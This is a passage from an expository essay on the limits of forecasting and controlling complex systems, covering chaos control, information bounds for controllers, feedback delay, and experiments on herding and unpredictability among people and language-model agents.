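Such systems can also have tipping points, where a small additional push moves them from one attractor to another. When De Marzo and colleagues temporarily added 35 agents that never changed their opinion, a group switched sides and did not switch back after those agents left. Before such a switch, a record of the group's average opinion may show little sign that another outcome is possible. A forecaster with a good enough model of the agents can still predict the tipping point, and mean-field theory located it fairly well in this case.

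In routing games, traffic can have more than one attractor for the same roads and drivers. The average flow is the same for every attractor, but the average travel time depends on the initial traffic pattern.

Averaging over many cases helps less when rare events are extremely large. Suppose the probability of a loss greater than x is x^(−1.5), for any x above 1. The average loss is 3, but the variance is infinite because occasional enormous losses dominate it. Making the error of an estimated average ten times smaller normally takes 100 times as much data, but here it takes about 1,000 times as much. If the exponent is −1 instead, the average itself is infinite, and the average of the recorded losses never settles as more data comes in.

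Large groups are also less predictable when their members make the same mistakes. If 10,000 voters decide independently by tossing a coin, the result is typically about half a percentage point away from 50 per cent. If the correlation between any two votes is 0.01, the gap is typically about five points, and adding millions more voters hardly reduces it. Traders who rely on the same forecast, or AI agents that run on the same model, could be similarly correlated.

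Long-run statistics also require rules that stay the same, or whose changes have stable statistics. In a review of the logistic map, the biologist Robert May argued that its statistical properties matter more in practice than its detailed patterns. Ayers and Radunskaya (2024), in *Noisy fixed points*, took up his suggestion by drawing a new growth rate r at random between 3.87 and 4 at every step, much as a population's growth rate varies with the weather. They proved that the map still has a single long-run distribution, which it approaches from any starting distribution between 0 and 1. If r drifts slowly from 3.82 to 3.83, however, even a perfect record of the past gives the wrong odds for the future.

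## Controlling a system whose path cannot be forecast

Long-run odds are little help for keeping a chaotic system in one particular state. But a controller who can keep measuring and correcting the system may be able to hold it there with forecasts only one step ahead.

### Holding the logistic map still

At r = 4, the logistic map has a fixed point at 0.75, but each step roughly doubles any small deviation from it and reverses its sign. From 0.756, for example, the next four values are 0.738, 0.774, 0.700 and 0.839.

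Suppose that a controller can change r slightly before each step. Left alone, a deviation of x − 0.75 becomes about −2(x − 0.75). Changing r by δr moves the next value by about 0.1875 · δr, because x(1 − x) is 0.1875 at the resting point. The change that cancels the deviation is therefore

δr = 2(x − 0.75) / 0.1875

When the value is 0.756, the controller raises r to 4.064, which makes the next value 0.7497 instead of 0.738. A second, much smaller change to r brings the value to within about a millionth of 0.75.

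Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published the OGY method for controlling chaotic systems in 1990. A chaotic attractor typically contains infinitely many unstable periodic orbits, which are cycles that the system would repeat forever if it started exactly on one. The OGY method keeps the system near a chosen orbit. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) lists laboratory systems in which the method has worked, including a vibrating magnetic ribbon, a laser, a loop of convecting fluid and an oscillating chemical reaction.

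If r can change by at most 0.1, the controller first has to wait until x is within about 0.009 of 0.75, because the correction is too small anywhere else. Under the long-run density q, x falls in that range on about 1.4 per cent of steps, or about once every 70. *The Control of Dynamical Systems* explains that chaos helps by offering a practically unlimited choice of orbits and by making small changes have large effects. If the system had settled into a stable cycle instead, small changes to r could only shift that cycle slightly.

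Measurement errors don't accumulate under this kind of control, because each correction uses a new measurement. If the controller measures x with an error of up to 0.001, a forecast from one measurement would be useless after about seven steps. The same error makes each correction miss by at most about 0.002, so the controller can hold the map within about 0.002 of 0.75 indefinitely.

The controller needs to know where the orbit is, how fast deviations grow near it and how changing r affects the system. It can estimate these from past behaviour, so the method can in principle work without the system's equations, as *Controlling synchronization in coupled area-preserving maps using stickiness* (2018) notes. Noise is a more serious problem. *Nonlinear feedback for control of chaos* warns that it can cause occasional bursts in which the system moves far from the chosen orbit. In the example,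 a random kick of more than about 0.009 would do this, and the controller would have to wait for the map to return near the orbit.

### Speed, precision and power

Some readers of AI Impacts' pinball calculation objected that a limit on forecasting 12 bounces is not a limit on playing pinball. They argued that faster control, better prediction and stronger intervention can substitute for one another. A controller that acts quickly can manage with rough predictions and weak interventions, while a slow one needs better predictions or more force.

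The horizon formula makes this argument more exact. Let δ₀ be the measurement error, P the largest error that one intervention can correct, and τ the time between interventions. The error must not outgrow P before the next intervention, so

τ ≤ (1/λ) · ln(P/δ₀)

This is the prediction horizon with P in place of the user's tolerance. Suppose a device can shift the pinball by up to a millimetre. If it acts after every bounce, it must measure the ball's position to within 0.2 millimetres. If it acts after every fourth bounce, it must measure to within 0.0016 millimetres, and if it acts after every twelfth, to within far less than the width of an atom.

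Where possible, acting sooner is usually better than measuring more precisely or using a more powerful device. A tenfold improvement in either precision or power lets the device wait only 1.4 bounces longer. A real pinball machine has no such device among the discs, so professional players mostly avoid the discs. They catch the ball on a flipper and aim for a ramp that returns it to the flippers.

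The same readers argued that the sensitivity that makes unstable systems hard to predict also makes them easy to control, so if one butterfly can cause a hurricane, another could prevent one. This works only if the controller knows when and where to release the butterfly. A nudge grows at the same rate as any error in the measured state, so a nudge smaller than that error stays smaller, and the controller can't tell whether it will help or harm. The OGY method avoids this problem by aiming only one step ahead, with nudges that are usually larger than the measurement error.

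### How many bits a controller needs

Suppose a deviation grows by a factor of a at each step, and the controller knows only that it lies within an interval. One step later, that interval is a times as wide. A message of R bits can identify which of 2ᴿ equal parts contains the deviation, which leaves an interval a/2ᴿ times as wide as the original. If R is less than log₂ a, the uncertainty grows without limit, whatever the controller does. By the data-rate theorem, a controller that must also cope with new disturbances needs more than log₂ a bits per step on average.

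On the pinball table, errors grow at least fivefold at each bounce, so the controller needs at least about 2.3 bits of information per bounce, or about 28 bits over 12 bounces. The controller can collect this information two or three bits at a time, but a forecast of all 12 bounces would require the same amount from a single measurement before the first bounce.

When growth is slower, very crude information can be enough to keep the state bounded. Suppose a = 1.5, each step adds an unknown disturbance of up to 1, and the controller receives only one bit per step, indicating whether the state is above or below zero. It pushes the state by 3 towards zero at every step. A state of 4 grows to 6, the push brings it back to 3, and the worst disturbance returns it to 4. A state just above zero ends up no lower than −4. A state starting between −4 and 4 therefore always stays in that range, whereas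 without control a deviation of 1 would grow to more than 3,000 after 20 steps.

This scheme would fail if a disturbance could be arbitrarily large. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) solves this problem for disturbances that are rarely very large. Its controller occasionally uses its one bit to check whether the state has left the expected range and, if it has, searches ever larger ranges until it finds the state. The paper proves that, for a controller restricted to a fixed list of messages, the minimum number of messages is the smallest whole number greater than a, which is two for a = 1.5 and six for a = 5.

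When several independent deviations grow at once, the bits required for each add up. The theorem is exact for linear systems. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains that for nonlinear systems, holding the state at a point, keeping it within a region and bringing it under control from anywhere are fundamentally different problems. The sum of a chaotic system's positive Lyapunov exponents is not automatically the right threshold, according to *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026).

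### Requisite variety

A controller also needs enough different responses. In the 1950s W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, called this the law of requisite variety. Suppose that any of eight disturbances can hit a system, and that under any one response, each disturbance leads to a different outcome. A regulator with two responses can then reduce the eight possible outcomes to four at best, and it needs eight responses to guarantee a single outcome. *Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (2015) defines variety as the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable possibilities, which turns the law into a subtraction:

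variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

Here that is 3 − 1 = 2 bits, or four outcomes. The law assumes that the system absorbs none of the disturbance by itself. A ball in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after any small push, so it needs no regulator.

Eight responses are no use to a regulator that can't tell the disturbances apart. *Leveraging Environmental Correlations* (2016) accordingly describes requisite variety in terms of the states that an adaptive system can detect as well as those it can control. In 2000 Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, derived a bound that takes detection into account. They measured disorder by entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify a system's state, and proved that

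entropy removed with feedback ≤ most entropy removable without looking + information gained by looking

A switch that is equally likely to be on or off has one bit of entropy. A controller can flip the switch or leave it alone, but without information about its position, the odds stay even either way. A perfect sensor provides one bit of information, so the controller can make sure the switch is off. A sensor that is right 90 per cent of the time provides 0.53 bits. A controller that acts on its readings leaves the switch off 90 per cent of the time, which reduces the entropy by the same amount.

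Touchette and Lloyd applied their bound to the OGY method. In the logistic map at r = 4, errors double on average at each step, which adds one bit of entropy, so the controller must gain at least one bit of information per step to offset it. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) extends this approach to chaotic systems with many variables and uses it to reduce drag in turbulent flow along a wall.

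The bound is a necessary condition for control but not a sufficient one, because a switch that is always in the wrong position also has no entropy. The bound also allows control without any information when the actions themselves remove disorder. For example, closing a road makes the number of cars on it predictable even if the city knows nothing about the drivers.

### Correcting an old error

Feedback can also fail because it arrives late. Suppose nothing makes the error grow by itself, and at each step a controller subtracts k times the error it saw d steps ago:

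new error = error − k · (error d steps ago)

If d = 0, each step multiplies the error by 1 − k, so the error dies out for any k between 0 and 2. If d = 1, k must be below 1, and if d = 2, it must be below 0.62. In general, the upper limit on k is 2 · sin(π/(4d + 2)), which is close to π/(2d + 1) for long delays. Doubling a long delay therefore roughly halves the strongest safe correction.

With k = 0.9 and an error that has been 1 for some time, the three cases develop like this:

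| Step | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No delay | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Delay of one step | 1.00 | −0.80 | −0.17 | 0.78 | −0.49 | −0.24 | 0.59 |
| Delay of two steps | 1.00 | −0.80 | −1.79 | 0.46 | 3.03 | 0.76 | −4.33 |

With a delay of two steps, the first correction almost removes the error, but the controller is still using old measurements and makes two more corrections of the same size. These produce a larger error in the other direction, and the controller overcorrects again. People do the same with a shower whose water takes a while to change temperature.

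Delay is more dangerous in a system that is already unstable. If the error grows by a factor a at each step and the controller's correction is k times the error one step ago, no value of k stabilizes the system once a is 2 or more. The OGY rule would therefore fail at r = 4 if every measurement arrived one step late.

A better controller would use the old measurement and its own recent changes to r to calculate the map's current state, and then correct that estimate. Feedback still requires prediction here, because the controller must forecast over the length of the delay. Each step of delay doubles the error in the estimate, so with a measurement error of 0.001, a seven-step delay would make the estimate about as useless as any other seven-step forecast.

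### Delayed checking among language models

Groups of language models often include verifiers, which are agents that check what the others claim. Checking takes time, and the other agents may have moved on by the time a correction arrives. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief*, asked whether this delay can make a group's beliefs swing back and forth. (He had already modelled a similar problem for regulators in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*.)

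In Itkin's model, each agent's belief is a number, and its error is its distance from the truth. In every round, agents move towards their neighbours' beliefs, a verifier pushes them towards the truth in proportion to their error d rounds ago, and faulty agents pull them away from it. The group's errors can be split into independent patterns, each of which follows an equation like the one above. If agents' messages arrive as late as the verifier's corrections, the strength of the agents' influence on one another also counts towards the limit on k.

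For a single agent, a constant pull g away from the truth leaves a lasting error of g/k, so a larger k reduces the error. With a delay of five rounds, however, k must stay below 0.285, so the lasting error is more than 3.5g. With no delay, k = 1 would reduce it to g.

Itkin first tested the threshold in a simulation that capped the size of the verifier's corrections. The first strength he tried above the predicted limit was 1.7 per cent over it, and it produced swings for delays of one, two and three rounds.

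He then gave six openly available language models eight questions with numerical answers. A program that had the right answer calculated each correction with k = 0.5. He instructed the agents to follow the correction and the other agents' estimates, and to use no outside knowledge. When corrections used the current estimate, the group's average swung above and below the right answer in at most 4 per cent of runs. When corrections used estimates from five rounds earlier, this happened in at least 96 per cent of runs for five of the models and in 58 per cent for the sixth.

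These results are weaker evidence than they look because the experiment imposed the equation it was testing. Itkin acknowledges that they show language models can pass on a delayed correction, but not that ordinary fact-checking follows the same equation.

Factual questions would be a better test. In June 2026 the first version of *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* reported that the effect vanished on them. It proposed that a factual answer can't overshoot the truth, since nothing is more correct than a correct answer. Itkin withdrew this conclusion in September after finding that, because of a programming error, two of the three delays he had compared were both zero. The reasoning also had a gap, because an error that can never go below zero can still cycle if faulty agents keep pushing. In one of his examples, the error repeats 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 1 forever.

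Itkin also ran a larger experiment with 400 new questions, in which three agents faced four others that always gave wrong answers, but it didn't settle whether delayed checking destabilises factual debates. Agents often declined to answer, and a delay of five rounds could have made the group's errors either more or less variable, depending on how one counts the rounds in which they declined. The share of answers scored as wrong hardly changed, falling from 11.8 to 11.1 per cent on one set of questions and staying at 7.8 per cent on the other.

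Delay may affect cooperation as well as accuracy. Nishimoto (2026), in *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, concludes that designers who want language-model agents to cooperate must pay attention to both communication delays and the rules of the institution.

### Controllers who see different things

Control becomes much harder when several controllers share the work and each sees only part of the system. Hans Witsenhausen demonstrated this in 1968 with a two-move example.

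A number x is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. Alice sees x exactly and may change it, for a penalty of 0.04 times the square of the change. Bob then sees the new value plus random noise with standard deviation 1, and has to guess the new value. His squared error is added to the penalty. Alice and Bob want to make the average total as small as possible, and they can agree on a strategy beforehand but can't talk during the game.

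If one controller made both moves and remembered everything, the best strategy would be linear, with each action proportional to what the controller had observed. For Alice and Bob, the best linear strategy gives an average penalty of 0.96. If Alice instead moves every positive number to 5 and every negative number to −5, Bob can almost always tell which of the two it is despite the noise, and the average penalty falls to 0.40. Alice's move both changes the state and sends Bob a message, which a linear strategy can't exploit nearly as well. For decades afterwards, nobody could find the best strategy even for this small problem.

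In 2002, Daniel Bernstein and colleagues analyzed how hard the general problem is. They considered agents who share a goal, know all the rules and probabilities, and plan for a fixed number of steps, but each see only their own observations. Planning with incomplete observations is PSPACE-complete for a single agent but NEXP-complete for two or more, which means that provably no fast method can solve every case with multiple agents.

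Each agent needs a plan that gives an action for every series of observations it might have made. With two possible observations at each step, a plan for five decisions has to cover 31 series. With two possible actions, there are 2³¹, or about two billion, plans for each agent and more than 10¹⁸ pairs of plans. A single agent can summarise its observations as a probability for each possible current state. Two agents can't do this separately, because the best action for one depends on what the other will do, which in turn depends on what the other has seen.

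This is a practical limit, since a computer with enough time could try every pair of plans. It applies to the hardest cases, and many real problems are easier. If the agents can share all their observations instantly and without penalty, they can plan as one agent, and the extra difficulty disappears.

### Paying learners to change course

A controller may also have to deal with agents who have their own goals. In the stag hunt, two hunters each get 1 if both hunt stag. A hunter who hunts hare always gets 0.5, and one who hunts stag alone gets nothing. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, and players who learn from experience can get stuck hunting hare.

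*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies a mediator who watches the players and can pay them but can't fine them. Suppose the mediator promises 0.55 to anyone who hunts stag alone and 0.05 to each hunter if both do. Hunting stag is then better by at least 0.05, whatever the other hunter does. As the players learn this, both come to hunt stag, and the mediator no longer has to pay the 0.55. In a longer game, the mediator can offer a smaller bonus.

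The mediator doesn't need to know the players' learning rule or forecast their path. Zhang and colleagues assume only that the players are no-regret learners. For games in which all players move at once, they prove that the average payment and the average distance from the desired equilibrium both shrink in proportion to T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds. Making both ten times smaller therefore takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

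The total payment must keep growing with the number of rounds, T. If it were capped at a fixed amount B, players who always chose hare would lose at most B by ignoring the offers. Averaged over enough rounds, that loss is negligible, so even no-regret learners might never switch.

Steering also depends on what the mediator can observe. In games with several moves, it may see only the moves players make, not what they would have done in other situations. Zhang and colleagues proved that steering can then be impossible if the payment in each round has a fixed cap. If the cap can rise with the length of the game, steering is possible, but the average payment and distance shrink only as T^(−1/8), so a tenfold improvement takes 100 million times as many rounds. To reach an equilibrium in which players randomise, the mediator may also have to recommend actions to them.

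All of these schemes require the target to be an equilibrium. Holding players at any other outcome would take payments that never shrink, because without them some player would always gain by switching to a different action.

To set the payments, the mediator must also know what the players want. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement with a mediator that varies the payments, observes how the players respond and works out their preferences to any desired precision. The number of rounds this takes grows only as a power of the size of the game. The mediator can then steer the players as before.

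The guarantees still require the players to be no-regret learners, so they don't cover the forgetful drivers on the two roads. In the drivers' two-day cycle, with a memory loss of 0.6, trips take about 24 minutes on average, while a driver who always took the main road would need about ten. Payments might influence these drivers anyway.

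## Experiments on groups of people and groups of language models

Nobody has written down the rules for a real crowd, as modelers did for the drivers, hunters and mediators in these models, so it is hard to identify why a forecast about a crowd failed. If a record company expects a hit and the song flops, the company may have known too little about the song or its listeners, or the same song might have been a hit if released to the same listeners on another occasion.

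Researchers can separate these explanations by running the same group many times from the same start. For anyone who makes a single forecast beforehand,

average squared error = variance of the outcome across runs + (forecast − average outcome)²

Suppose a song wins 2 per cent of all downloads in half of the runs and 10 per cent in the other half. A forecast of 10 per cent has an average squared error of 32, and the best possible forecast, 6 per cent, has an error of 16. That remaining error is the variance across runs, and learning more about what the runs have in common can't reduce it. But if the runs differ in some way that nobody recorded, a forecaster who knew about that difference could do better.

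Because people can't take part in an experiment twice as if for the first time, researchers randomly assign them to several groups that are alike on average. With a language model, researchers can instead start again from exactly the same state.

### Eight copies of a music market

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports an experiment, known as Music Lab, that used this method. The researchers recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and showed them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to a song, rate it and download it. Some, chosen at random, saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest each entered one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads, and nobody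 could see the counts in another world.

Salganik and colleagues measured a song's appeal by its share of downloads among people who chose independently. They measured unpredictability by taking the difference in a song's share between every pair of worlds and averaging over all the songs. They also split the independent participants in half at random 1,000 times and compared the halves, because any two groups differ a little by chance.

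The experiment had two versions. In one, each visitor saw the songs in a grid in random order. In the other, the songs appeared in a single list with the most downloaded at the top, which made popularity much harder to ignore. In both versions, success was more unequal in all eight worlds than among the independent participants, and the worlds differed from one another by more than the random halves did. Both effects were stronger with the ordered list. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

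Pólya's urn, a classic model, shows how such differences arise. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball, and each ball drawn at random goes back with another of the same colour. In every run the share of red balls settles at some value, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The final shares in two runs differ by 33 percentage points on average, whereas the share of heads in two groups of 700 people tossing fair coins differs by about two. The music market is less extreme than the urn because songs differ in appeal and visitors can ignore the counts.

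Salganik and colleagues conclude that this kind of unpredictability "cannot be eliminated simply by knowing more about the songs or market participants". That is true of knowledge about the songs and about participants in general. But different people visited each of the eight worlds, so a forecaster who knew every visitor's tastes and place in the queue might have predicted which songs would win in each. Music Lab therefore demonstrates only a practical limit, although no record company will ever have such data. To demonstrate a precision limit, the experiment would have had to show that even a tiny error in those data could change the winners.

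### How far a post will spread

Forecasting gets much easier once the first results are in. Before the first draw from Pólya's urn, the best forecast of the final share has a typical error of 29 percentage points. After 100 draws, the current share is typically within five points of the final one. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, call this use of early results "peeking". A film's opening weekend, for example, predicts its total revenue well but comes too late to help anyone decide which film to make. The researchers argue that many impressive claims about predicting success rely on peeking, and they studied only forecasts made before the start.

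They measure the best possible forecast by how much outcomes still vary among items of the same quality:

F = (average variance of success at a given quality) / (total variance of success)

F ranges from 0, when quality completely determines success, to 1, when success is pure luck. A forecast based on quality can explain at most a share 1 − F of the variance in success (its R²). As with the completeness measure for economic theories, a model should be judged against this ceiling rather than against perfect prediction.

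Martin and colleagues tried to predict the size of cascades on Twitter, in which users share a post with their followers, who may share it again. They had far more data than most forecasters, including how well identical content had spread before. Their best model still explained less than half of the variance in cascade size.

That result alone doesn't show how accurate forecasts could be, since a better model might explain more. They also simulated posts spreading through a network similar to Twitter's, where they could give the forecaster perfect knowledge. Much better forecasts were then possible, but only if all posts were about equally good. The best possible accuracy fell substantially if the forecaster's estimates of quality were slightly wrong or if quality varied slightly between posts.

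A simpler model shows why small errors matter. Suppose each person who shares a post leads R others to share it on average, where R is below 1. The average cascade then has 1/(1 − R) sharers, which is 10 if R is 0.90 and 20 if R is 0.95, so mistaking 0.90 for 0.95 doubles the forecast. Even knowing R exactly doesn't help much in predicting how far a single post will spread. If the number of people each sharer leads to share follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, cascade sizes at R = 0.90 have a standard deviation of 30 around their average of 10.

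The randomness in these models is an assumption, because the programmer lets chance decide whether each user shares. Martin and colleagues cite an earlier study by Bakshy and colleagues as evidence that the real Twitter is also random. The forecasts in that study matched actual cascade sizes almost perfectly on average (R² of about 0.98) but explained only about a third of the variance between individual cascades. However, someone who knew nothing about the individual posts and predicted the overall average for each one would also be right on average. The Twitter data are therefore evidence of a practical limit that would be very difficult to reduce, but they don't show how much of the remaining error is true chance.

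### Lives that nobody can run twice

Forecasts of people's lives are harder to interpret because researchers can't repeat a person's childhood. Salganik later organised the Fragile Families Challenge to test such forecasts, and its results appeared in 2020. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes its design. A long-running study had followed more than 4,000 American families since a child's birth. The organisers gave 160 research teams the data from birth to age nine, withheld some of the data on six outcomes at age 15, and asked the teams to predict those outcomes. The best predictions were not very accurate, and a simple statistical model did almost as well.

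*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that accuracy is hard to compare across these outcomes. In the data the teams received, 23 per cent of families reported job training, 21 per cent a layoff and 6 per cent an eviction. A prediction that no family will face eviction is therefore right 94 per cent of the time, even if it uses no information about the families.

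The teams used very different methods. Some started from social theory, while others gave a computer as many variables as possible. Poor modelling is therefore unlikely to explain why they all failed. But they all used the same data, which may have lacked important facts.

To find out what was missing, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families at length. In an earlier version of the paper, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), they combined the interviews with a standard way of splitting prediction error into two parts. The first comes from differences between people whose recorded data are identical, and the second from failing to learn the best prediction for people with those data. For example, a survey that ends at age nine can't record an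 illness at age 12, which adds to the first part. A type of family that appears only twice in the data adds to the second, because two cases are too few to learn from. The researchers conclude that life outcomes will often be hard to predict even with large datasets and complex algorithms.

*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026) reports low predictability for hundreds of life outcomes, which suggests that the six outcomes were not unusually difficult. Machine learning again did little better than a simple procedure. The paper notes that its results come from one dataset and that other data or methods might do better.

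These studies support a practical limit on prediction. Surveying more families would reduce only the error from learning, whereas asking new questions might reduce the error from missing facts. Part of the unpredictability may be true chance, but no study can measure how much because each life happens only once.

### Thirteen language models in the music market

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the Music Lab design with 13 language models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-R1 and several small versions of Gemma 3. For each model they created 12,960 agents (168,480 in all), each with an age, gender, country and taste in music. Of each model's agents, 1,440 worked independently and the rest formed 16 worlds of 720.

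Agents took turns seeing the titles of 48 newly written songs, picking four, reading their lyrics and deciding which of the four to recommend. In eight of the worlds, agents also saw how many recommendations each song had received, with the titles in random order (weak influence). In the other eight, the most recommended titles came first (strong influence). All the agents in a world used the same model.

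Hashemi and colleagues measured how far each world moved away from independent judgement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σᵢ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

where pᵢ is a song's share of recommendations in the world and qᵢ its share among independent agents. They calculated the same quantity from the original Music Lab data. On average, the models' divergence was about nine times that of people under weak influence and four times under strong influence.

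These ratios overstate the gap, because divergence grows roughly with the square of a small shift in popularity. If two songs are equally popular among independent agents, a world that splits 60–40 has a divergence of 0.02. A world that splits 80–20 has moved three times as far, but its divergence is 0.19. The models' independent choices were also more concentrated on a few songs than people's were, so more songs had a tiny qᵢ, and any of these that becomes popular adds a lot to D.

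The unpredictability measure from Music Lab, which compares worlds with one another, gives a smaller gap between models and people. Models that reason step by step before answering were slightly less predictable than people on average, while the other models were more than twice as unpredictable as people. All 13 models were less predictable than people under weak influence, but GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were slightly more predictable than people under strong influence.

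More capable models herded less. The rank correlation between divergence and a model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from many tests, was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. Hashemi and colleagues don't claim that capability causes the difference, since the models also differ in size, design and training. They expect later models to herd less on simple tasks like this one, but warn that harder tasks and social pressure could increase herding.

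They also checked what best predicted a song's popularity in a world. The table gives correlations with its share among independent choosers, which measures appeal, and with its share among the world's first 30 participants. (For the first 30, the comparison is with everyone who came later.)

| | Appeal, weak influence | First 30, weak influence | Appeal, strong influence | First 30, strong influence |
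| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models (average) | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models (average) | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |

Among people, appeal predicted outcomes better under weak influence, but the first 30 visitors predicted them better when popular songs came first. For the models, the first 30 agents were the better predictor on average at both levels of influence. In the most extreme case, Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, the correlation was 0.998 for the first 30 agents and 0.12 for appeal, so these worlds were very hard to predict before the start but very easy to predict after 30 agents had acted.

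A crowd can also correct an early mistake. Hashemi and colleagues tested for this by splitting the choices in each world into an earlier and a later half and comparing each half with appeal. Among people, the later choices matched appeal better in 15 of 16 worlds. Among the models, the match improved in some worlds and worsened in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. The researchers note that the models might still correct themselves in a longer run.

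Flint and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger groups of language models were easier to predict. The difference probably arises because Flint's agents remembered only their last five encounters, so the influence of lucky early choices faded, whereas a recommendation count permanently includes every early choice.

### Why the human comparison is only qualitative

Hashemi and colleagues treat the human figures as a rough benchmark because people and models did not do the same task. People listened to songs by real bands, chose how many to try and decided whether to download them. The agents read lyrics, always tried four songs and made recommendations. Under weak influence, people saw a grid and the agents saw a list. Such details affect the results. When agents could try 12 songs instead of four, both divergence and unpredictability fell, although the main patterns remained. Measuring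 how much of the gap comes from the agents being language models would require a new experiment in which people did the agents' task.

People tend to choose songs near the top of a list even when the order is random, while most of the models hardly did. Some of what looks like human herding in the ordered lists may therefore be a habit of starting at the top. This suggests that the true gap between people and models may be larger under strong influence.

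As in Music Lab, a better-informed forecaster could know how the worlds differed. Chance entered through the agents' invented characters, the order of the titles and the models' random choice of words. Anyone who had the models, the prompts and the computer's random numbers could in principle replay a world and get the same winners. The unpredictability for someone who knows only the model and the songs is therefore a practical limit.

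### Committees that change their minds when the question is reworded

*Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026) reports an experiment in which committees of five language-model agents discussed a policy question for 20 rounds and then chose one of three options. The 12 questions covered immigration, health, income, climate, speech and AI governance. In every round, each agent wrote an argument and stated how strongly it favoured each option. Part of the experiment involved no randomness.

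For the test without chance, they ran a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on a single graphics processor with every source of randomness switched off. When they repeated a discussion exactly, they got the same text and the same decision. They then wrote 20 versions of each question, changing the phrasing or formatting but not the facts, numbers or options. The committees' preferences drifted apart over the rounds on almost every question, and the final decision often changed.

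To measure the drift, Shimao and colleagues averaged the five agents' preferences in each round and calculated the distance D(t) between the averages of different runs. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of D(t) over rounds 3 to 20. If distances grow exponentially, the slope is the growth rate per round, much like a Lyapunov exponent.

They give specific rates for a separate test on one of the health questions, which used commercial models over the internet. The runs differed even though the wording stayed the same and the models' temperature, a setting that controls randomness, was zero. Some committees used GPT-4.1-mini for every agent, and others used five different models. In some committees, each agent also had a role, such as chairing the discussion or defending people's rights.

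| Growth rate per round | One model | Five models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No roles | 0.022 | 0.095 |
| Roles | 0.054 | 0.052 |

At a rate of 0.022, the distance between runs grows by a factor of about 1.5 from round 3 to round 20, and at 0.095 it grows by a factor of five. Errors in the logistic map at r = 4, which have a rate of 0.693, grow fivefold in less than three steps. Adding roles or mixing models raised the rate, but doing both gave a lower rate than mixing models alone, so more diversity doesn't always raise the rate.

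Most of these rates could arise without any amplification of earlier differences. If each round only added fresh random noise of the same size, the distance would grow with the square root of the number of rounds, and fitting the same line to that curve would give a slope of about 0.05. Only the committee with five models and no roles had a rate clearly above that. Shimao and colleagues acknowledge that the commercial models provide weaker evidence of growth from small differences than the test without randomness.

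That test has no fresh noise, but the agents received the question again in every round, so the rewording kept influencing them throughout the discussion. It was therefore more like a small error in the law than a small error in the starting state. A comparison with agents who each answered once, without discussion, gives better evidence of amplification. Rewording often changed a deliberating committee's decision more than it changed these agents' joint decision, although not for every question.

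Shorter memories reduced the drift. Agents normally saw the last 15 arguments. The growth rate fell in all four questions tested when they saw only the last three, and also in two questions where they saw only the latest one. Agents who keep responding to old arguments presumably preserve old differences. Removing the role of chair, who combined the others' arguments, also lowered the estimated rate in all five questions tested, though the evidence was strong in only two.

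Shimao and colleagues say their rates are practical measures of instability and don't prove chaos in the mathematical sense. The test without randomness also doesn't show that measurement precision limits prediction. A text can be copied exactly, so a forecaster with the same model and hardware could run the discussion in advance. The limit is a practical one for people who don't yet know how somebody will word the question. It is still a good reason not to rely on a single run. Someone who wants to trust a committee's advice can reword the question 20 times and check whether the answer stays the same.

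### Rounding errors

Commercial models can give different answers at temperature zero partly because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds another 0.4, it rounds the result to 100 both times. If it adds the two 0.4s first and then adds 100, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Graphics processors split long sums into parts and may combine them in a different order each time, so the same model can produce slightly different numbers from the same input.

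Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, made tiny changes to the numbers that represent a prompt in two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, and compared the results after the last layer. The smallest changes usually vanished completely. Slightly larger ones could trigger a jump whose size depended mostly on rounding, and still larger ones had the effect expected from the model's equations. Calculating with more digits moved the boundaries between these ranges but didn't remove them.

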